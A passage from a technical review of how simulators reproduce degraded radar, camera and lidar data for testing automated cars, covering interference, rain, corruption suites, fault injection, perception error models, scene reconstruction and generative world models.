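where P₀ is the transmitted power, G is the antenna's gain (how strongly it concentrates the waves in one direction), λ is the wavelength, R is the distance and L stands for losses. The radar cross-section, σ, measures how strongly an object sends the waves back. The power falls with the fourth power of distance because the waves spread out on the way to the object and again on the way back. If a radar can just detect a car with a cross-section of 10 square metres at 200 metres, it can detect a pedestrian with a cross-section of 0.5 square metres at about 95 metres.

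The cross-section is difficult to calculate because it depends on an object's shape and orientation as well as its size. A flat metal panel acts like a mirror, so a tilt of a few degrees can send most of the echo away from the radar. Three panels that meet at right angles reflect the signal straight back, so engineers use these corner reflectors as test targets.

Small movements can change the strength of a car's radar echo because the waves reflected from its different parts overlap. Automotive radars operate at about 77 gigahertz, where the wavelength is just under 4 millimetres. If two parts return equally strong waves that arrive in step, the combined power is four times that of one part alone. If one part moves 1 millimetre further away, its wave travels 2 millimetres more and arrives about half a wavelength late, so the two waves almost cancel out. A digital model of a car is rarely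 accurate to a millimetre, so a simulator can at best match the average strength and variation of the echoes, not each echo.

Materials add further uncertainty because radio waves pass through some surfaces. In the indoor tests of *RadarTwin* (2026), the simulator put objects at the right distance and correctly ranked materials by echo strength. But a filled bottle returned a stronger echo in reality than in the simulation because of the liquid inside it, and the real recordings contained more clutter (unwanted echoes) from fixtures missing from the virtual room. On a road, fences, kerbs and drain covers could have the same effect if the simulation omits them.

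### Ghosts and interference

Suppose a car is 40 metres ahead and a guard rail runs 4 metres to one side. Echoes that bounce off the rail on their way back arrive from the rail's direction, so the radar reports a ghost car behind the rail, about 40 metres ahead and 8 metres to the side. If the simulated rail is 1 metre out of place, the ghost moves by about 2 metres. If the echoes bounced off the flat side of a lorry instead, the same error could determine whether the ghost appears in a traffic lane.

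Radar waves can also bounce back and forth several times, producing a row of ghosts at regular intervals behind a real object. Kung and colleagues look for this pattern in recordings, estimate the position and strength of its source, and reproduce the ghosts for nearby viewpoints as part of a learned reconstruction of the scene. They also model receiver saturation, in which a very strong echo overwhelms the radar and raises the signal at all distances in that direction.

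On 13 real drives, including two in rain and two in snow, the reconstruction matched unseen radar images much better than an earlier method that left out such noise. However, the test images were taken between the images used to build each reconstruction. The method also reproduces a ghost only when the radar is close to the distance and angle at which the ghost originally appeared, so it could not predict the ghosts that a newly added lorry would cause.

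Interference comes from other radars that use the same frequencies. Their signals can be strong because they travel only one way, so their power falls with the square of distance. *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (Longman, Mardiks and colleagues, 2026) simulated a six-lane motorway with 49, 143 or 334 vehicles. With few vehicles, the radar detected its target more than 95 per cent of the time. In heavier traffic in which most vehicles had radars, this could fall below 20 per cent. Detection was worse at the middle density than at the highest, because other vehicles blocked more of the interfering signals in the densest traffic. A simulator that ignored this blocking would get the worst-case traffic density wrong.

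The General Motors team also tested the simulation outdoors. Fifteen interfering radars raised the real radar's background noise by 6.5 decibels, enough to shorten its range by 31 per cent. The simulation was within 1.5 decibels of the measurements. By the radar equation, a 1.5-decibel error changes the predicted range by about 9 per cent. The agreement is good, but the radars and targets stood still in a simple layout, so the test supports the noise calculation more than the detection rates in traffic.

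In the field, another radar's range fell from 200 to 80 metres with 30 interferers. The signal dropped most when the last ten came on, because their waveform resembled the radar's own.

As with lidar, the type of failure depended on the software that separates echoes from noise. One radar used a fixed threshold and reported many false objects under interference. Another raised its threshold along with the noise, which avoided the false objects but hid weak targets.

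In *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*, Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026) also found a high risk of radar malfunction in simulated dense traffic, in their case with a radar on every vehicle. Changing frequency from one pulse to the next helped most, as long as the radars had a wide enough band to share.

### Rain in the air and water on the cover

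At the British test site, the echo from a target 175 metres away fell by 20 decibels, or 99 per cent, in rain of more than 100 millimetres an hour. Smith and colleagues calculated the expected loss from measured raindrop sizes. Their estimate followed the measured loss well, but was too low at the peak and in the lighter rain later. They suggest that hail and wet surfaces caused the difference.

A second instrument sent a signal at the same frequency from a transmitter to a receiver 150 metres away, both behind protective covers. The same calculation greatly underestimated the signal's loss and how long it took to recover after the rain. Water on the covers may be part of the reason.

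The radar's echoes also grew steadily weaker during one foggy morning, although visibility stayed about the same, and one target's echo did not recover when the fog lifted. The researchers attribute this to water collecting on the targets and the sensor. A simulator that treats radar as immune to fog would not reproduce this effect.

Kang, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, measured what water and dirt do to a radar signal that passes through a plastic plate:

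| Layer on the plate | Loss in one direction |
|---|---|
| Dry dust | Up to 3 dB |
| Wet mud | About 10 dB to more than 20 dB |
| Thick water | More than 20 dB |

The signal crosses the cover twice, so a one-way loss of 6 decibels becomes 12 and halves the radar's range. A loss of 10 decibels each way would reduce a range of 200 metres to about 63. These may be severe cases, because the plate lay flat during the measurements and much of the water would run off an upright cover. A measured loss is easy to add to a simulator, but it is much harder to predict how much water or mud will collect, where it will sit and when it will dry.

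Tests in artificial rain can also mislead. Xia and colleagues report that a setting of 50 millimetres an hour at the CARISSMA test facility produced an average of only about 31. Engineers who entered the set rate into a correct radar model might reject the model because it predicted more signal loss than they measured.

### Ray tracing, statistical models and learned models

The most accurate way to simulate a radar is to solve Maxwell's equations, which describe electric and magnetic fields, but *RadarGen* (2025) notes that this takes too much computation for real-time use. Most physical simulators therefore trace rays that reflect off or pass through objects in the scene.

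In *Validating NVIDIA DRIVE Sim Radar Models*, NVIDIA compares its own ray tracer with a real radar. Engineers placed corner reflectors at 1,211 positions on an open test site and recreated the site in simulation. The real and simulated radars had similar-sized errors in distance, angle and echo strength, and their speed measurements also agreed well.

The simulator did worse with two reflectors close together. When one stood half a metre behind the other at a distance of 50 metres, the real radar's long-range scan always merged them into one detection, but the simulated radar did so in only 5 per cent of scans. In a driving test, the simulated radar could therefore report a pedestrian and a parked car as two objects when the real radar would report only one. NVIDIA attributes the mismatch to incomplete specifications and the supplier's undisclosed detection software. It still considers the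 separation "close enough", which is too generous for a safety test, and it had not yet tested cars or pedestrians.

*RadSimReal* (Bialer and Haitman, 2024) simulates a radar without details of its internal workings. It traces rays through a CARLA scene to find the points that reflect radio waves, and calculates each point's strength from its material, angle and distance. It then replaces each point with the radar's point spread function, the blurred shape that a single small target leaves in the radar's output, and adds noise. Engineers can measure this shape with a corner reflector. Keeping only the central part of the shape, which contains 99 per cent of its energy, makes the calculation about 1,000 times faster.

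To test the simulator, they trained three car detectors on simulated or real radar images and ran them on real ones. One of the detectors, a network called U-Net, achieved these average precision scores, with a required overlap of 50 per cent:

| Real test data | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on simulation | Trained on another real dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADDet | 55.5 | 57.6 | 14.0 |
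| CARRADA | 44.7 | 44.0 | 30.8 |
| CRUW | 56.5 | 55.5 | Not tested |

These results for purely simulated training data are much better than those from the lidar snow experiments. They also show that a detector trained on one set of real recordings can perform poorly on another, although the CARRADA training set was small. But all three datasets used the same prototype radar, and the scores cover only cars. The scores also do not show whether a detector would fail on the same scenes in simulation and in reality. The method assumes that the radar blurs every echo in the same way, which would not hold if a strong echo saturated the receiver or mud covered part of the radar.

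Statistical models generate radar detections from patterns in recorded data instead of tracing the paths of the waves. *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (2021) includes a model that learns how radar points scatter around a vehicle, with the number of points depending on distance. The study compares it with a ray tracer and an ideal radar in simulated recreations of real test drives. Statistical models are fast and can reproduce the random appearance of radar data. However, they cannot predict that a particular guard rail will cause a ghost detection, and they cannot represent a wet radar cover unless someone has recorded one.

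Learned models generate a full radar image. In *There and Back Again*, Weston, Parker Jones and Posner (2020) trained a network to turn simulated maps of surface height into radar images, using real radar recordings that did not have to match the maps. A second model, trained only on the generated images to label parts of a scene, came within four percentage points of one trained on real data. According to Bialer and Haitman, however, such generators need a large set of recordings for each type of radar, mounting position and environment.

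*Controllable Radar Simulation with Waveform Parameter Embedding* (2025) lets the user set the properties of the radar's signal, but its output still depends on the description of the scene. Its FID against real radar data, where lower means closer, was 35.8 when the description came from lidar and 47.1 when it came from a camera.

*RadarGen* also creates radar points from camera images. This could be a serious problem when testing whether radar can compensate for a camera dazzled by glare, because the simulated radar would lose the same objects as the camera. Engineers would have to generate the radar data from a clear image and then add the glare to that image.

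### Which degradations simulators reproduce

For a known sensor, the evidence supports roughly these judgements:

| Sensor | Modelled well | Modelled crudely | Seldom modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Even fog in daylight, photon noise, saturation | Falling rain, drops on glass, flare, dirt | Flickering lamps, drops that run or dry |
| Radar | Loss from rain in the air, noise from known interferers | Ghosts, clutter, merging of nearby objects | Wet or muddy covers, receiver saturation |

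The most worrying gap is in modelling water on the sensors, which can affect cameras, lidars and radars at once and remain after the rain stops. After the downpour at the British test site, all three types of sensor took time to recover, at different rates. A simulator that restores clear signals as soon as the rain stops would leave out the period when the car may drive faster on a drying road while its sensors are still wet.

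## Corrupted recordings, injected faults and perception error models

Developers can also test hard conditions without simulating a sensor in full. Three simpler methods each leave out part of the chain from the road to the brakes:

| Method | Where the disturbance enters | What the test gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption suite | Recorded images and point clouds | The car's reaction, because the recording is fixed |
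| Fault injection | Sensor data on their way to the driving software | Often the physical cause, because the program imitates only the symptom |
| Perception error model | The list of objects that the planner receives | The sensors and the perception software |

### Corruption suites

Researchers build a corruption suite by applying artificial disturbances to clean recordings, each at several strengths called severity levels. Because the objects in the recordings are already labeled, researchers can compare a detector's scores on the clean and altered versions. An early suite for driving, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), took 15 camera image corruptions, including types of noise, blur and weather, from earlier work on image classification and gave each five severity levels. Developers were not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the suite was meant to measure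 how a detector handles disturbances absent from its training data.

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to lidar in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*. Their 27 corruptions cover weather, sensor noise, motion, distorted objects and misalignment between sensors. The team applied them to KITTI and nuScenes, two public sets of recorded drives, to make KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. Researchers still use both, for example in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026). Other suites are narrower. Robo3D tests lidar-only systems, and *MultiCorrupt* (2024) tests lidar-camera fusion.

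Fog shows how a corruption works. For lidar, Dong and colleagues used the method of Hahner and colleagues, which weakens each recorded echo and moves some points to where the fog would return a stronger one. The five severity levels are five values of the extinction coefficient, α, from which one can calculate the visibility and the loss of signal:

| Severity | α (per metre) | Visibility | Signal left from a target at 50 m |
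|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 600 m | 61% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 300 m | 37% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 150 m | 14% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 100 m | 5% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 50 m | 0.25% |

For the camera, the suite uses an image-editing library's fog effect at the library's own levels 1 to 5, which cover the picture with a grey layer of 10 to 50 per cent opacity. At level 5 this layer halves the contrast at every distance, whereas real fog with 50 metres of visibility would leave about 74 per cent of the contrast at 5 metres and 5 per cent at 50 metres. The lidar and camera data therefore simulate different fogs, although both are labelled "severity 5". This matters most for fusion, which depends on how much one sensor can still detect when the other cannot.

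To score a detector, Dong and colleagues average its AP over all corruptions c in the set C and all five severities s:

AP_cor = (1/|C|) · Σ_c (1/5) · Σ_s AP_c,s.

The relative corruption error is the share of the clean score that the detector loses:

RCE = (AP_clean − AP_cor) / AP_clean.

The lidar detector PV-RCNN scored 54.5 for pedestrians on clean KITTI data and 40.4 on average over 19 corruptions, a relative loss of 26 per cent. The average hides large differences, as the detector scored 55.0 in rain but 0.7 in fog. The other three lidar detectors tested on pedestrians also scored below 4 in fog, so an engineer who read only the averages would miss a near-total failure. This failure may be due more to the way the corruption simulates fog than to fog itself, since PV-RCNN scored about 42 for pedestrians in the real dense fog that Hahner and colleagues used, although on different recordings.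 The average also depends on which corruptions the suite includes. Eight of these 19 distort individual objects and only four represent weather, but each counts equally.

Severity levels have no fixed physical meaning. The heaviest rain that KITTI-C applies to lidar is 7.3 millimetres an hour, while the British test site recorded more than 100. Dong and colleagues adjusted the levels so that a person could still find the objects in nearly all of the altered data. This is sensible for comparing detectors, but it means that level 5 is not the limit of perception. Other suites use different scales. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023), "light" noise adds 0.1 per cent extra points to a scan and "heavy" noise adds 50 per cent. An engineer checking whether a car can drive with 100 metres of visibility can look up severity 4 for the KITTI-C lidar, but no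 level of the camera corruption corresponds to that visibility.

Corruption suites make it easy to compare detectors or check whether a new version is worse. But they test in open loop, so they cannot show whether a car with degraded perception would slow down in time. KITTI also provides no timestamps for its frames, so Dong and colleagues could not use it to test what happens when one sensor lags behind another.

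### Faults in a running system

Fault injection also tests how the car reacts to faulty sensor data. A program sits between the simulator and the driving software and alters the sensor data as they pass through. It can drop a sensor's messages to imitate a dead sensor, delay them, or add noise. At 20 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds makes a stationary object ahead appear 4 metres further away than it is. The program can also rotate the lidar's points to imitate a knock to its mounting. A sideways rotation of 2 degrees shifts an object at a distance of 50 metres by about 1.7 metres, which could place a parked car in the driving lane. To imitate lost synchronisation, the program pairs a camera image with a lidar scan from another moment.

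Matos (2025), in *Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles*, silenced sensors or added severe noise to them in CARLA, with the open-source driving software Autoware in control. The study started the faults at set points on a route, such as a stop sign or a pedestrian crossing, and compared these runs with fault-free ones. Faults in the lidar and in the gyroscope, which measures the car's rotation, led to erratic driving and collisions, but Autoware tolerated other faults better.

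The toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* has 94 fault routines, including 26 for radar, which most earlier tools leave out. It can apply a fault to consecutive frames (a burst), and it labels every frame with the fault and its severity. The published examples alter recordings, so they are more useful for testing software that detects faults than for showing how a car would respond.

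FADE is a method for testing how well a whole driving system tolerates camera and lidar faults. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) applied it to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They modelled 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults, some representing damage, such as a cracked lens, and others outside causes, such as mud or strong light. The models are fairly simple. Raindrops on the lens, for instance, are slanted streaks of the original image mixed with random noise, so they do not bend light as real drops do.

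For each fault, FADE generates 100 traffic scenarios and first runs each one without the fault. If Apollo drives safely, FADE repeats the scenario with different settings of the fault. A genetic algorithm keeps the settings that bring the car closest to a collision or push it furthest from its original path, then combines and varies them. The fault-free run helps researchers avoid blaming a fault for a crash that would have happened anyway.

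These are some of the average numbers of safety violations over ten repetitions:

| Camera fault | Violations | Lidar fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked lens | 34.2 | Lidar turned | 95.0 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Lidar shifted | 90.6 |
| Mud spots on the lens | 24.9 | Rain, snow or mud on the cover | 85.8 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Camera turned | 0.6 | Loss of laser beams | 60.8 |

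A turned lidar affected Apollo much more than a turned camera did. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo relies on the lidar for the positions of obstacles and uses the camera mainly to classify them, so a turned lidar puts obstacles in the wrong place and the camera cannot correct the error. A turned camera would presumably matter much more in a car that relies on cameras alone. When a shift in white balance gave the camera image a red tint, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped. When the tint was yellow, it mistook yellow lights for green and drove on. Strong light caused considerably more violations when it affected the camera and the lidar together than when it affected either alone, as one would expect if each sensor normally compensates for the other's errors.

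The algorithm searched for harmful settings, and random settings caused fewer violations. A "safety violation" also includes blocking another road user or failing to reach the destination, so some of these cars may have stopped rather than crashed. The figures therefore do not mean that a turned lidar causes an accident 95 per cent of the time.

The violation counts also depend on how researchers model each fault. Tian and colleagues tested Apollo with corruptions from an existing suite, using the same scenarios and search. The suite's brighter images caused 9.6 violations, compared with 28.1 for FADE's overexposure, and its misaligned sensors caused 52.5, compared with 95.9 for FADE's version. Tian and colleagues regard the higher counts as evidence that FADE is more effective, but a harsher fault also produces more violations, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which version is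 closer to a real fault.

They therefore recreated some of the simulated failures on a real car running Apollo. They covered parts of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved or turned the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at the sensors. Cardboard boxes replaced people and vehicles. On average, 60 per cent of the violations from a covered lens recurred in the real car, as did 82 per cent of those from a turned lidar and 92 per cent of those from strong light. The rest were false alarms, at least in these trials. Because the team repeated only scenarios that had failed in simulation, the trials could not show whether the real car would fail in scenarios that the simulated car had passed.

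### Errors without sensors

A perception error model replaces both the sensors and the perception software. It takes the simulator's true list of objects, removes some, shifts others, and passes the result to the planner. This needs far less computing than simulating images and point clouds, so engineers can repeat a scenario hundreds of times.

*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that divides the area around the car into zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, and distinguishes four levels of visibility according to how much of an object is hidden. The model has two parts for each combination of zone and visibility. The first is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. An object is either detected (1) or missed (0). The probability that a detected object is still detected at the next step is a₁₁, and the probability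 that a missed object reappears is a₀₁. The second part gives each detected object a position error by drawing the ratio of perceived to true distance, and the error in direction, from a two-dimensional normal distribution.

To fit the model, the researchers ran Apollo's perception software on the 1,000 recorded scenes of nuScenes and matched its detections to the labelled objects, which have labels twice a second. They then counted the transitions. If w_kl is the number of times an object went from state k to state l, the estimated probability is

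a_kl = w_kl / (w_k0 + w_k1).

Suppose detected objects in one zone stayed detected 190 times and disappeared 10 times, while missed objects stayed missed 30 times and reappeared 10 times. Then a₁₁, the probability that a detected object stays detected, is 0.95, and a₀₁, the probability that a missed object reappears, is 0.25. In the long run the model misses an object one-sixth of the time, and a miss lasts four steps, or two seconds, on average. If a simulator applied the same probabilities ten times a second, the average miss would last only 0.4 seconds. Many zones contain few objects, so the researchers also smoothed the estimates by pulling each zone's values towards those of its neighbours.

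### Why the timing of misses matters

A miss rate alone does not determine whether a car is safe. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and its detector processes ten frames a second. A pedestrian on the pavement comes into view 120 metres ahead, so she would be in view for 80 frames if the car did not slow down. She steps into the road when the car is 40 metres away. The car starts to brake 0.3 seconds after a frame first shows her on the road, and it slows by 7 metres per second squared. It needs about 21 metres to stop:

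15 × 0.3 + 15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 20.6 metres.

It can therefore afford to miss her in the first 12 frames after she steps out, but not in the first 13.

If the detector misses a woman on the road in 20 per cent of frames and each miss is independent, the chance of 13 misses in a row is 0.2¹³, or about one in a billion. The car would nearly always detect her within two or three frames. If its tracker keeps an object for a second after the last detection, later misses would do no harm.

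Now suppose the detector still misses 20 per cent of the 80 frames, but all 16 misses form one unbroken run that starts when she steps out. The car travels 24 metres before it detects her on the road, which leaves 16. It covers 4.5 metres before it brakes, and hits her at

√(15² − 2 × 7 × 11.5) = 8 metres per second.

The recall over these frames is 80 per cent in both cases. Even if the run of misses started at a random moment, it would cause a collision about 6 per cent of the time. Low sun or dirt on the lens would tend to produce such a run, because they last from frame to frame.

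A Markov chain can represent both cases. With a₁₁ = a₀₁ = 0.8, the misses are independent and last 1.25 frames on average. With a₀₁ = 0.0625 and a₁₁ = 0.984, the long-run miss rate is still 20 per cent, but the average miss lasts 16 frames. An engineer who fits only the miss rate and draws each frame independently would remove the dangerous long misses from the test.

### What the model showed about Apollo

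Piazzoni and colleagues fitted one version of their model for perception with a front camera alone, one for lidar alone, and one for camera, lidar and radar together. They then ran Apollo 500 times with each version in three simulated scenarios: a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, a slow vehicle ahead, and both together. They treated a gap of less than a metre as seriously as a collision.

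With lidar alone or with all the sensors, the car always kept more than a metre away. With the camera alone, it came within a metre in 99.2 per cent of the runs with the pedestrian, 61.6 per cent of those with the slow vehicle, and 59.0 per cent of those with both. Runs with both were safer than those with the pedestrian alone because the vehicle ahead made Apollo drive more slowly.

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, but placed her so inaccurately that Apollo did not foresee the collision. Comparing detection rates alone would not have shown this. However, the model draws a new position error at every step, so a pedestrian's reported position can jump suddenly. If real errors change more smoothly, the model may exaggerate how badly Apollo predicts her path.

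The model also treats each object separately, although glare that hides one pedestrian is likely to hide the person beside her too. The model cannot create phantom objects, because it only alters objects that exist. Engineers can add phantoms by hand, as in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, but they have to decide where the phantoms appear and how long they last.

Piazzoni and colleagues set a strict standard for a perception error model, requiring that the car behave with the model as it would with its real perception system. They acknowledge that checking this properly would require physical tests, which they did not carry out.

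### The errors that matter most to a planner

Random samples from an error model may never include the rare combination that causes a crash. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, therefore search for errors that look harmless by the usual scores but still cause a collision. Their method works on a planner whose inner workings are unknown:

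1. Hide one vehicle from the planner for a whole simulated drive. If the car crashes, that vehicle matters.
2. Shorten the hidden period by repeatedly trying a point halfway between a start time that causes a crash and one that does not. Do the same for the end time.
3. Restore random parts of the hidden period, with small errors in position and orientation. Keep a change only if the perception score rises and the car still crashes.

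Two planners were tested in five CARLA scenarios, after the system had been tuned until it survived 100 random samples from an error model in each scenario. The search still found collisions in all five. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the first two steps left 48 missed detections, and the third reduced them to one in 390, with an average position error of 6 centimetres. The errors were concentrated when the two cars were close together, and in some cases a series of small shifts misled the tracker. Most of the error sequences scored better than 99 per cent of the real detector's results on nuScenes.

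It is unclear how often such errors would occur on the road. When Sadeghi and colleagues made small random changes to the errors, many of the collisions disappeared, so the dangerous combinations may be rare. But 100 samples without a crash rule out only crash rates above about 3 per cent, and a real car would need a far lower rate. The other vehicles also repeated fixed movements, so they could not swerve or brake to avoid the collision, although Sadeghi and colleagues report that letting them react made little difference in these scenarios.

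### Errors that nobody has recorded

Engineers fit error models to mistakes that a perception system has already made. A model fitted to clear-weather recordings contains no information about dense fog, and smoothing between zones only spreads the same errors more evenly. This is a serious limitation for rare conditions, which have the least data. A physical sensor model can calculate how a new kind of fog would weaken a signal, though the result may be inaccurate.

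Sadeghi and colleagues reply that finding a dangerous error and estimating its probability are separate tasks. An engineer can impose a three-second miss on the planner without having recorded one. If the car crashes, the engineer knows that such a miss would be dangerous, whatever its cause. In the pedestrian example, the analysis produces a requirement that perception must not miss a person on the road for more than 12 frames in a row at that speed and distance. The team can then test the real sensors in a fog chamber, or drive with a dirty lens, and look for misses longer than that.

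The reply is convincing within its scope, but an error model cannot supply the missing probability. It also finds only the kinds of error that its designers allow. The search by Sadeghi and colleagues could hide, move or turn a vehicle but could not add a false one, so it would never have found a crash caused by braking for a vehicle that wasn't there.

Error models also need a list of objects to alter. If an end-to-end system doesn't produce one, engineers have to disturb the sensor data instead.

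## Reconstructed and generated scenes for rare events

A corrupted recording still shows the original street from the original positions. Neural reconstruction turns a recorded drive into a 3D scene that software can render from new positions, with road users moved or added. Generative world models produce streets, weather and objects that no test car has recorded.

### From a recorded drive to a 3D scene

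A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a function, usually a neural network, that gives the colour and density at every point in a scene. To compute a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera, samples points along it and adds up their colours:

C = Σ Tᵢ · (1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ)) · cᵢ, where Tᵢ = exp(−Σ σⱼδⱼ) over the samples j in front of i.

Here cᵢ is the colour of sample i, σᵢ is its density, δᵢ is the distance to the next sample, and Tᵢ is the share of the sample's light that reaches the camera. The same exponential describes light in fog, and the method in effect models the whole street as fog that is almost absent in the air and extremely dense at surfaces.

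3D Gaussian splatting replaces this function with many soft ellipsoids, each with its own position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. The program projects them onto the image and blends them from front to back. If a ray meets an ellipsoid with an opacity of 0.6 and then one with an opacity of 0.9, the first supplies 60 per cent of the pixel's colour and the second 36 per cent. *InstDrive* (2025) uses this method for driving scenes because it renders in real time and is easier to edit than a radiance field.

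Both methods fit the scene by repeatedly rendering a view that the car recorded, comparing it with the real image, and adjusting the scene to reduce the difference. Versions built for driving often fit the road users separately from the background, so that engineers can move, delete or copy them. Some also render lidar. NeuRAD, a method from 2024, models the widening of the laser beam and the loss of some returns.

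The reconstructed scene only has to look right from the recorded positions, and a car records a poor set of positions because it mostly drives straight ahead. Suppose a sign almost directly ahead is 20 metres away, but the program places it 22 metres away. The error hardly shows from the recorded path. If the simulated car moves 2 metres to the side, however, the sign appears about 10 pixels out of place in an image 1,600 pixels wide that covers 70 degrees. The new position may also reveal surfaces that no camera recorded, such as the pavement behind a parked van.

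A reconstructed scene keeps the weather and lighting of the original drive because a camera records the combined effect of surfaces and the light on them. One drive on a sunny day doesn't provide enough information to separate the two, so the program may store a shadow as a patch of dark road. If an engineer then deletes the car that cast the shadow, the shadow remains. Fog is easier to add because the reconstruction supplies the distances that the fog equations need, but turning noon into night means replacing nearly all the light in the scene.

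### Detectors in reconstructed streets

Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, compared three camera-based detectors on real images and on NeuRAD's versions of the same images. NeuRAD had not seen these images, but it had been fitted to others taken just before and after them, so this was a fairly easy test. The agreement score treats the detections on one set of images as the correct answers for the other, which shows whether a detector makes the same mistakes on both:

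| Detector | Mean average precision, real images | Mean average precision, reconstructed images | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 77 |

PETR and BEVFormer performed equally well on real images, but an engineer who compared them only in the reconstruction would have concluded that BEVFormer was much better. Most of the drop in performance came from missed and false detections, so a simulation built this way could produce many false alarms.

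Training the detectors on images with NeRF-like flaws reduced the gap. BEVFormer's score on reconstructed images rose to 33.0, while its score on real images fell slightly, to 37.5. PETR also improved on reconstructed images, but its score on real images fell more, from 38.6 to 31.4. A developer who adapts a detector this way has to use the adapted version in the car, or the simulation will have tested different software from what the car runs.

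When the researchers moved the adapted BEVFormer's viewpoint 2 metres sideways, its score fell from 32.3 to 26.9 and its agreement with the real detections fell from 77 to 60 per cent. No real images existed for the new positions, so some of this drop may have come from harder viewpoints rather than poor rendering. That is likely, because a model that maps lane lines and road edges scored only 5.2 when the team turned the cameras by 90 degrees, but reached 17.3 after training on rotated views.

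Lindström and colleagues left out all night scenes and heavy rain because no reconstruction method for driving could handle lens flare or spray. This seriously limits testing of degraded sensors. Flare and drops on the lens move with the camera, so a program that reconstructs a fixed 3D scene cannot place them correctly.

Reconstruction has improved since then, partly by using generative models. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents a world model and also uses it to repair blurred or missing regions in reconstructed images. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) renders what the car observed and uses a generator to fill in the rest. These repairs make the images look better, but the filled-in pavement behind the van is a guess, and a real pedestrian could have been standing there.

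### The Waymo World Model

Waymo announced its world model on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). A world model here is a learned model that generates how a scene and its sensor data change in response to actions. Waymo built its model in two stages.

Waymo started from Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Google DeepMind had trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied collection of videos, most of them presumably unrelated to driving. Waymo then trained the model further for its own cars, and at this stage the model learned to produce lidar data, which ordinary video does not contain, in the format of Waymo's sensors.

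Engineers can control the result in three ways. They can set the car's actions, for example to test whether it could safely have kept going where it actually gave way. They can change the layout, including the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also describe the time of day, the weather or an entire scene in words. The model then generates matching camera images and lidar point clouds. It can also use an ordinary dashcam video to show how a Waymo car would have perceived the scene.

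Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded suburban street with floating furniture, an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex and a car-sized tumbleweed. Waymo also says that the model's scenes stay realistic on routes too far from the recorded drive to reconstruct well.

The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waymo cites internal benchmarks showing the "highest level of realism to date" but gives no figures. It also cites its cars' low rate of serious crashes, but this is weak evidence that a simulated scene, such as an encounter with an elephant, is accurate, since the cars could be safe for many other reasons. One of its cars drove into a flood in April,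 but this is not evidence against the world model, because the car had detected the water.

### NVIDIA, Wayve, Tesla and Baidu

Waymo has not published its model's design, but *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes a similar one in detail. NVIDIA started from Cosmos, its general video model, and trained it on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. At each step, the model receives a text prompt, a drawing of the lane lines and of boxes around the other road users, and a memory of the frames it has already generated. It then generates a short piece of video in a few diffusion passes. The driving software responds to this video, the simulator moves the car and redraws the boxes, and the next step begins.

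The four-camera version produces video in pieces of about half a second, so the driving software in NVIDIA's closed-loop tests chose a new path only every 0.533 seconds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 8 metres in that time, which makes the simulator poorly suited to measuring how quickly a car reacts to a pedestrian. Video quality also declines over a drive. NVIDIA measured a Fréchet video distance (the video equivalent of FID) of 96 in the first five seconds of a 20-second drive and 268 in the last five.

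NVIDIA's evidence that the generated video is accurate enough is that an off-the-shelf detector and a lane finder could locate many of the vehicles and lanes it was supposed to contain. However, NVIDIA compared versions of the model only with each other, not with real video, so the results do not show how much accuracy the detector lost on generated video.

The other evidence is a comparison of four driving systems in 501 scenes. OmniDreams ranked them in the same order as NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction-based simulator. NVIDIA overstates this result when it calls it "direct evidence" that the model is a faithful stand-in for the real world. Three of the four systems were the same software with four, two or one cameras, so their order was easy to predict. The comparison was also with another simulator, not with real driving, and included only incidents within 4 metres of the recorded path,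 where nothing very unusual was likely to appear.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* shows unusual objects only as pictures. When the researchers pasted such an object into the first frame, the drawing of the scene had no box for it, and the video became inconsistent. They fixed this by training a version of the model with some of the boxes missing. But an object without a box has no recorded position, so if the simulator uses the boxes to detect collisions, it could let the car drive through the object without registering a crash.

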